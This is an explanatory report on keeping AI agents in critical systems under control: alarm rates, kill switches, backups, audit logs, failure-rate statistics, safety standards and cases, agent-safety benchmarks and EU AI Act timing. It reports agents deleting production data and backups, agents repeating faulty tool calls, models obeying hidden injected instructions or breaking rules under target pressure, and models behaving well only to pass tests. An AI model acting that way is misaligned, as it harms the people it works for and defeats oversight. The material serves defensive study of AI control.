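If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the detector raises about 101 alarms. Shutting the agent down for 15 minutes to investigate each alarm would take more than 25 hours a day, so the agent could never keep up with its work. If each alarm holds back only the suspicious action, the rest of the work continues, and a clerk who needs two minutes per alarm spends about three and a half hours a day reviewing them. That clerk will see roughly a hundred false alarms for every real one and may stop reading them carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem among cyber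 security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day.

Automatic stops can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. With 101 false alarms for each real one, a stop is worthwhile if the loss it prevents is more than 101 times the cost of a false stop. At that rate, holding a payment at a cost of $10 makes sense if the average harmful payment would lose more than $1,010, while shutting down a production line at a cost of $5,000 makes sense only if the average accident would cost more than $505,000. A reactor explosion would cost far more than 101 false shutdowns, so an automatic shutdown can be justified for a reactor even if most of its alarms are false.

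Raising the catch rate for harmful actions from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because it adds less than one real alarm per million actions. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a second detector with the same error rates checks everything the first one flags, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain per million actions. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models reading the same log.

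The company can also monitor fewer actions. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful actions are among 9,000 changes to suppliers' bank details. A detector that checks only those changes raises about 89 real alarms and 89 false ones. Half the alarms are now real, which supports Partnership on AI's idea of concentrating monitoring where the stakes are high, but the detector does not check the other ten harmful actions.

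A short delay before a trip can filter out brief disturbances. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a simulated refinery steam plant in which a trip with a lower setting acted only after a fixed delay. This gave the ordinary controls time to recover from a milder failure and avoided an unnecessary shutdown. The delay uses up part of the process safety time, so it suits hazards that develop slowly enough.

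### Four kinds of stop

A kill switch is a control that fully or partly stops a system from acting. The table shows four kinds of stop for an agent that pays a company's bills.

| Kind of stop | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | The bank cancels the agent's credentials and everything it has queued | Wages go unpaid, and tasks may stop halfway |
| Suspension of new actions | The agent completes payments in progress but starts no more | A payment in progress may be the harmful one |
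| Reduced authority | The agent may pay only regular suppliers, up to $200 each | The fault may affect those payments too |
| Handover to a simpler controller | A fixed program pays wages and rent from an approved list | The list may be out of date, and unusual bills have to wait |

For a physical process, a handover of this kind is the runtime assurance described earlier, in which a verified backup controller takes over.

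The best choice depends on what staff know about the cause. If an attacker may have the agent's password, the bank should cancel the password at once. If the agent has misread one supplier's invoices, reducing its authority is enough. If nobody knows the cause, the bank can suspend new actions while staff investigate, provided that nothing already in progress could do serious harm.

Every stop has to cover the work the agent has started as well as the agent itself. Ending the program leaves scheduled payments in the bank's queue, and other agents that the agent started may keep running. A stop can also interrupt a task that is safe only when complete. If the agent has taken money out of one account but not yet put it into another, the stop should let the transfer finish or reverse it.

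### When stopping does harm

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how stopping can itself become a hazard. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they can first request confirmation from the company. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

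Some taxis waited in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive (2025)). Unlike halting in traffic, parking at the kerb is a safe state for a taxi, but the car has to keep driving to get there. Asking for confirmation had presumably worked when a few lights failed, but it broke down when one event made many cars ask at once. Waymo announced an update to let its cars cross such intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but the cars will have to make the right decision without help more often.

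A detector that often stops a chemical plant for no reason adds danger as well as cost, because the plant must then be restarted. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) calls startups and shutdowns significantly more hazardous than normal operations, and cites an industry finding that incidents occur five times more often during startup. A 2010 study led by ExxonMobil found that half of process safety incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, according to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*.

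The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system also impeded payments across the financial system. Members also noted that agents may act too fast for the usual escalation process to be followed before someone uses the switch. These were members' views, not Bank policy.

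Others at the same meeting thought some high-risk uses might need their own controls, such as predefined circuit breakers. In June, the consortium discussed agents that might drive customers' behaviour on a large scale, a use that would need stronger controls, including kill switches.

Suppose a bank's agent releases 50,000 payments an hour and a fault sends 1% of them to the wrong account. A two-hour shutdown prevents 1,000 wrong payments but holds up 99,000 correct ones, including wages and house purchases. If all the errors are in the 5% of payments that go to new recipients, suspending only those payments prevents the same 1,000 errors and delays 4,000 correct payments.

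This favours partial switches, but the bank has to build them before the fault occurs, and to use them it has to know which payments are affected. While the bank is finding out, the agent sends another 500 wrong payments every hour. A full shutdown is still the right choice if the errors are large, irreversible and spreading. The members' objection is strongest where the agent is the only way to make payments, so a bank needs a simpler way to send the essential ones before it can safely shut the agent down completely.

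### Backups and the limits of restoring them

An agent may make its own mistake worse by trying to repair it. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. In up to 22.2% of runs in Kraishan's test, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault. Staff should therefore suspend the agent and save the current state before anyone starts repairs.

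Restoring data requires a copy that the agent cannot change or delete. According to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware), an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air. A separate login for the backups would keep out an agent that has the main password. Someone also has to restore a copy regularly on a spare machine to find out whether the backup works and how long recovery takes.

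Backups have to go back further than the longest time an error could go unnoticed. Suppose a company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, and an agent starts wrongly altering suppliers' addresses. If the company notices 45 days later, every remaining backup contains some of the errors. Also keeping one backup a month for a year would preserve a copy from before the errors began, at little cost.

An old backup also conflicts with later records in other systems. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. Rerunning the agent is no substitute for a backup, because in Kraishan's test two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

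Breeden raises larger options for banks after a cyberattack. Key firms might need a completely separate system to switch to, or the ability to rebuild core software quickly on empty machines. One bank might also take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. These options would also help after an AI failure, as long as the replacement system does not use the same faulty model.

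### Separating the agent's acts from people's

Staff need to know which actions were the agent's to undo them without undoing everyone else's. Abdelwahab writes that in the PocketOS case, Railway's software handled the agent's request like any other authenticated command. A log that identified users by token alone could not have distinguished the agent from an employee.

Each agent needs its own account, and the log should record the agent, the model version, the person it was working for, the action and the result. The agent must be able to add to the log but not edit it, since *Towards an Agent Operating System* lists deleted evidence among the ways agents fail. Many companies may have to build such logging themselves. Partnership on AI's *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that current software for building agents does not consistently produce the records needed to monitor them.

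AI can help people read the logs. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its AgentRx tool was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating an agent's failure than simply prompting a language model, and 22.9 points more accurate at naming the root cause. These gains are relative to a weaker method, so staff still need to check the diagnosis before acting on it.

### Running the system by hand

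A manual fallback depends on people who still know how to operate the equipment. The official guidance for operational technology warns that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill. Accidents during plant startups give some indirect evidence of the danger, because operators run many automatic systems manually at that time (CSB, 2005). Three of the 38 significant incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 occurred while staff were starting continuous equipment, and they killed 22 people (CSB, 2005). Some plants also start up so rarely that staff have little experience of the steps (AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon*, 2005).

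These accidents do not measure how fast skills fade. AIChE also lists unclear instructions, valves in the wrong position, tired operators and pressure to resume production, any of which could cause an accident even with experienced staff.

The evidence for practice drills is weaker still. Members of the Bank of England's consortium recommended wargaming, in which people act out a failure to see how it might unfold, and thought it could be useful where a person cannot approve every action. Breeden similarly favours simulations in which firms respond to one another over several rounds. Both proposals are sensible, but neither shows that drills shorten real outages.

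A drill at least replaces guesses in the timing condition with measurements. Suppose the water works stops supplying the town, whose reservoir holds six hours of water. In a drill, the operator on call takes 40 minutes to respond and two hours to drive to the works, then three hours to set a safe dose by hand and refill the treatment tank. The total of 5 hours 40 minutes leaves 20 minutes to spare. If staff who have not practised need an extra hour, the reservoir runs dry. Managers who learn this from a drill can enlarge the reservoir, station someone closer or practise more often.

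### Learning from the failure

Before the agent returns to work, someone has to decide what has changed since the failure. It is safer to restore the agent's authority in stages, starting with reading and making recommendations, and to move to the next stage once independent checks confirm the agent's output. The consortium's June minutes include four proposed steps that also work as a plan for the next incident: identify the type of failure, decide which signals would reveal it, list the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and prepare controls to contain it.

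Organisations can also learn from each other's failures, and one member of the consortium suggested standard reports of AI incidents for this purpose. Such reports need updating as the facts become clearer. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, states that the agent deleted all the backups, but the off-site copy survived.

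## Evidence that the system is safe enough to act

An agent that causes a serious failure once every two months on average has about a 60% chance of getting through any given month without one. A month without a serious failure is therefore weak evidence that an agent should be given more authority, or be given its authority back after a failure. Simple statistics show how long a trial has to be.

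### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one that gives exactly 5%:

**e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n**

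If a system runs for n hours without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the failure-free run is not enough evidence to establish that.

The AI controller at the ENEOS chemical plant ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, in its first trial. Four years of nearly continuous use would total roughly 35,000 hours.

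| Hours without failure | Upper bound on failures an hour | What the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (35 days) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | A failure every 12 days |
| 35,000 (4 years) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | A failure every 16 months |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 10⁻⁵ | A failure every 11 years |

The earlier reactor calculation assumed that the optimiser issues a dangerous command once every ten years, which is about 10⁻⁵ an hour. It would take over 30 years to support that figure from operating experience alone. After four years without a dangerous command, a cautious company would still have to assume 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 a year. With the same alarm and trip, that gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ explosions a year, 75 times the target.

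If one failure occurs in n hours, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n per hour, so supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour takes about 474,000 hours.

A company with 100 identical plants could collect 300,000 hours of operating data in about four months. But if all 100 run through the same mild summer, the data will not show how the system handles frost. Published trials can also mislead. If 20 companies each test a controller for n hours, and its true failure rate is 3/n per hour, about one company will see no failures, and that company is the most likely to publish its results.

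### What a model update does to the record

The rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A new raw material, a replaced sensor or a new version of the AI model can change the failure rate.

Suppose a supplier updates the model every three months, or about 2,190 hours. No version runs long enough to bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 1.4 × 10⁻³ an hour, or about one failure a month, even if the agent has been in service for ten years. Hours run by earlier versions count only if the company has a separate reason to believe the new version is no worse. That is hard to establish for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere.

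A plant operator can avoid the problem by keeping one version in use and testing its successor alongside it. This may be impossible if the model runs on the supplier's computers. The contract should then require notice of every change and enough time to test it.

### What functional-safety standards ask for

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets a maximum failure probability for safeguards that are rarely needed and a maximum failure rate for systems in constant use. The last column applies the rule of three.

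| Level | Rarely needed: may fail at most | Constant use: dangerous failures an hour | Clean hours needed to support that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

For software, the standard relies mainly on how engineers develop it. They must analyse the hazards, specify what each safety function has to do, check the design against the specification at every stage and control later changes. Someone independent must then assess the work. If an ordinary control system wasn't built to these rules, a company may not assume that its dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The same limit applies to an AI optimiser, however well it has performed.

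A neural network fits this process badly because it has no line-by-line logic that engineers can compare with a specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can only influence one, and AI that is fully separate from one. It also sorts AI technology by whether existing standards are enough, extra methods could fill the gap, or no adequate methods are known. The report gives guidance without setting requirements, and the two bodies have been working on a fuller specification. For now, the easiest course is to keep the AI separate from the safety function, as in the reactor whose optimiser cannot change the trip.

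### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes its parts as a claim, an argument for the claim and the evidence supporting the argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". For example, a safety case for a dosing agent at one water works does not cover a works that draws from a different river or has a larger pump.

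*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds explicit doubts, called "defeaters". The table shows a simple case for the imaginary waterworks with the smaller dosing pump.

| Part | At the water works |
|---|---|
| Claim | No water with more than 2 mg/L of chlorine reaches the town |
| Argument | By day the pump is too small to exceed 2 mg/L. At night the second analyser and its valve divert any stronger water |
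| Evidence | Measurements of the pump at full speed, and 60 monthly tests in which the valve worked every time |
| Doubt | If one of the river pumps is out of service, the daytime flow may halve, and the dosing pump could then reach 4 mg/L |

Given this doubt, the town depends on the valve by day as well as at night, so the argument must also consider how reliable the valve is. The rule of three applies to tests as well as hours, so after 60 successful tests, the chance that the valve fails when needed could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successful tests.

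Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to refute each doubt or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They also recommend asking whether the evidence would support the opposite claim equally well. For example, a year without an overdose is little evidence that the valve works if the agent never requested too much chlorine, because a broken valve would have the same record.

### Where AI assurance can go wrong

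Bloomfield and Rushby have long experience with critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI development. They see three main dangers in assurance: it may address the wrong risks, its methods may be too weak for the risks it does address, and its claims may not be explained to the public.

Aviation shows the danger of addressing the wrong risks. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and none from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI safety frameworks focus too narrowly on extreme misuse and neglect ordinary errors.

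Weak methods are a problem partly because the required reliability can be so high. A critical aircraft system may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers can justify such a figure because they understand how their software works. A neural network mostly has to be tested from outside, with random tests or deliberate attacks, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that these methods "deliver very low confidence". They use the phrase "the fox guarding the henhouse" to describe relying on adjustments to the model itself.

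Their alternative is to put most of the burden on simpler safeguards around the AI. This works best when producing a good answer is hard but checking it is easy. Choosing a chlorine dose requires a forecast of the river water, but checking that the dose is below 2 mg/L takes one comparison. Simple safeguards are also easier to test. If the reactor's trip has to work 999 times in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 successful tests. At ten minutes each, these take about three weeks, compared with more than 30 years for the optimiser. (Quick tests cannot reveal a valve that sticks after a year without use, so the trip still needs regular checks in service.)

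Bloomfield and Rushby consider arguments based on physical limits stronger than arguments based on probabilities. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. The smaller dosing pump supports the same kind of argument, as long as enough water is flowing.

A second AI system is harder to count as a safeguard, because it may share the first one's faults. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a separately developed system improves safety, but find it very difficult to show by how much. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, describes a telecoms specialist who wants one AI system to write a program and another to write its guardrails, on the same principle as having different people develop and test software.

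Bloomfield and Rushby argue from experience in other industries and did not test an AI system. If accidents come mainly from missing requirements, as their aviation evidence suggests, the simple safeguards they propose can pass every test and still guard against the wrong hazard. For example, the chlorine valve would not detect the harmful by-products that the earlier hazard list missed.

### What agent-safety benchmarks measure

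A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with rules for scoring the answers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. Some test whether an agent will commit a crime when asked, while others hide instructions in its emails or reward it for breaking a rule.

Most of these tests take place in conditions very different from those of a working plant or payment system. Thirty-four of the 40 use isolated environments with simulated or restricted tools, and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refuses every request can get a perfect score. Only two consider how severe a harm is. None focuses mainly on robustness, such as whether an agent still behaves safely when someone rewords the task. Li and colleagues also found no case where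 the scores had been validated against real incidents.

They then compared 12 models on four benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm:** 50 requests to carry out harmful tasks.
- **AgentDojo:** up to 250 attacks through hidden instructions, in five simulated workplaces.
- **InjecAgent:** 50 attacks through hidden instructions.
- **ODCV-Bench:** 40 scenarios, each in two versions, in which pressure to meet a target tempts the agent to break rules. Li and colleagues used published results for this one.

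The table shows how often four of the models behaved unsafely.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured the overall agreement between the benchmarks' safety rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they show no agreement. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

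Some disagreement between the benchmarks is reasonable, since refusing to commit fraud and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills. InjecAgent also contributed little to the comparison because 10 of the 12 models tied at zero. The contrast between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to dismiss, because both test resistance to hidden instructions, yet three models failed every attack in one and resisted every attack in the other.

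Li and colleagues think the 100% scores are genuine because models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five workplaces. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would also give consistent rankings. Whatever the cause, two buyers who each saw only a different one of these two scores could reach opposite conclusions.

An agent that passes every test can still fail later. When an agent has no failures in 50 attacks, Li and colleagues give an upper bound of 7% on its failure rate. (The rule of three gives 6% because it defines the bound slightly differently.) At a 7% failure rate, an agent that faced 100 such attacks a year would fail about seven times.

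### Why a score is not a failure rate

A benchmark score gives the share of test tasks that went wrong. The number of harmful payments at a particular company depends on two more figures:

**harmful payments a year = attacks a year × chance that the agent obeys × chance that the safeguards fail**

Suppose two companies use the same agent, which obeys 5% of the hidden instructions in a benchmark and does so at the same rate in use. The first company receives ten invoices a year with such instructions, and its bank blocks 90% of the resulting payments. It can expect 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 harmful payments a year, or one every 20 years. The second company receives 1,000 such invoices a year and has no other safeguard, so it can expect 50 harmful payments a year.

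The 5% figure may not apply to either company, because real attackers can keep rewriting an invoice until it works, and the company's agent may have different tools and instructions from the one tested. The figure is even less applicable to a physical process. A test of email attacks does not cover river water conditions or stuck sensors, so it cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous chlorine doses an agent will request in an hour.

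Benchmarks are more useful for finding reasons to distrust a system than for showing that it is safe. A model that obeyed 42% of the hidden instructions in the InjecAgent benchmark should not both read outside email and control payments without strong safeguards. Running the same tests before and after an update can also reveal that the new version is worse.

### Letting evidence set the agent's authority

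Staged release starts a new agent with little authority and extends it as evidence accumulates, as ENEOS did.

The rule of three can determine how quickly a payment agent is given more authority. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments a month and the company can accept an average loss of $2,000 a month from the agent's mistakes.

| Payments checked without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments a month at that rate | Highest cap on a payment |
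|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 | $200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | $20,000 |

In every row, the number of wrong payments times the cap is $2,000, so the cap rises only in proportion to the evidence. The agent starts by drafting payments that it cannot send. A clerk decides on each payment without seeing the draft, and someone then compares the clerk's decision with the agent's draft.

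Small payments are not good evidence about large ones. Large invoices may have more complicated terms, and a fraudster may wait until the payment cap is high enough to make fraud worthwhile. Before raising the cap, the company should have the agent draft larger payments too.

At 1,000 payments a month, reaching the last row takes two and a half years, and the supplier will probably have changed the model by then. The company can shorten the next trial by running the new version on thousands of old invoices for which it knows the correct payments. A chemical plant has no equally good shortcut, because its records show how the process responded to the old model's commands, and the new model may give different ones.

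The company must also be able to reduce the agent's authority in response to new evidence, and it should decide in advance what will trigger this. For example, it could return the agent to drafting after a payment to an unapproved account or a change of model. A sudden rise in the number of payments that the bank blocks should prompt a review even if no money has gone missing. It also helps if permissions expire every month unless someone checks the results and renews them, because the agent then loses authority if nobody has time to check.

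These rules matter most when a company is in a hurry. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a practitioner who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies says he learned from experience that the problem was people bypassing the process for assuring autonomy, not autonomy itself. Another practitioner thought assurance methods were several steps behind deployment.

### What buyers cannot see

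Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) analysed 333 sources for *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review of AI in engineered systems published by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity. They concluded that the growing use of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle. They question whether reliable assurance is possible when models can invent facts, their results are hard to reproduce, and some can behave well just to pass a test.

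Coldicutt and colleagues also found that companies often cannot see how suppliers built the AI they are buying. A water company may not know what data a model learned from, which other firms' software it relies on or what failures earlier customers had. The company then has to leave large gaps in its safety case. They call for "end-to-end" assurance, which covers suppliers as well as the finished system and continues after the system enters service. In the summary *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt suggests that narrower AI and small models may be easier to assure.

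The review's search took 20 days and included news reports and social media posts as well as academic research. The review usefully surveys known concerns but does not measure how often poor assurance leads to accidents. Its broad definition of safety also includes working conditions and environmental damage, which a safety case for one plant would not normally cover.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

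Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system usually either has one of the uses listed in an annex to the law or is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure among its examples. The table applies the rules to systems like those discussed so far. A separate law, described earlier, now covers machinery.

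| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that grants, cuts or reclaims public benefits | High-risk | The list covers access to essential public services |
| Model that decides who can get a loan | High-risk | The list covers credit scoring |
| Dosing agent at a water works | Probably high-risk | The list covers safety components in the water supply |
| Optimiser at a chemical plant | Often not | Chemical plants are not on the list, so it depends on the equipment |
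| Agent that pays invoices or trades shares | Usually not | The list does not cover ordinary payments or trading |

The classification does not depend on how large an accident the system could cause. A chemical reactor optimiser may fall outside the high-risk rules while a credit model falls within them, although other laws on industrial accidents still apply to the plant.

The meaning of "safety component" changed in July 2026. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only to optimise performance does not qualify, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by calling a dangerous controller an optimiser. The definition leaves room for dispute when another safeguard might prevent the harm. A water company might argue that its agent's failure endangers nobody because a separate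 valve stops any overdose, and a regulator might answer that the valve can fail too.

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and security. It sets no general maximum failure rate, so a company still has to decide how many hours of operation without failure, or how many successful tests, are enough.

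None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from **2 December 2027** for the listed uses and from **2 August 2028** for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to countries that had not set up the necessary authorities in time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on how suppliers manage quality, had been published by then and that the rest were still in development.

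If a water company puts its dosing agent into service before December 2027, the duties apply only after a significant change to the agent's design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant design change may depend on the case. The company would be wise to assume that it does, because the old model's operating record is not good evidence about the new one.
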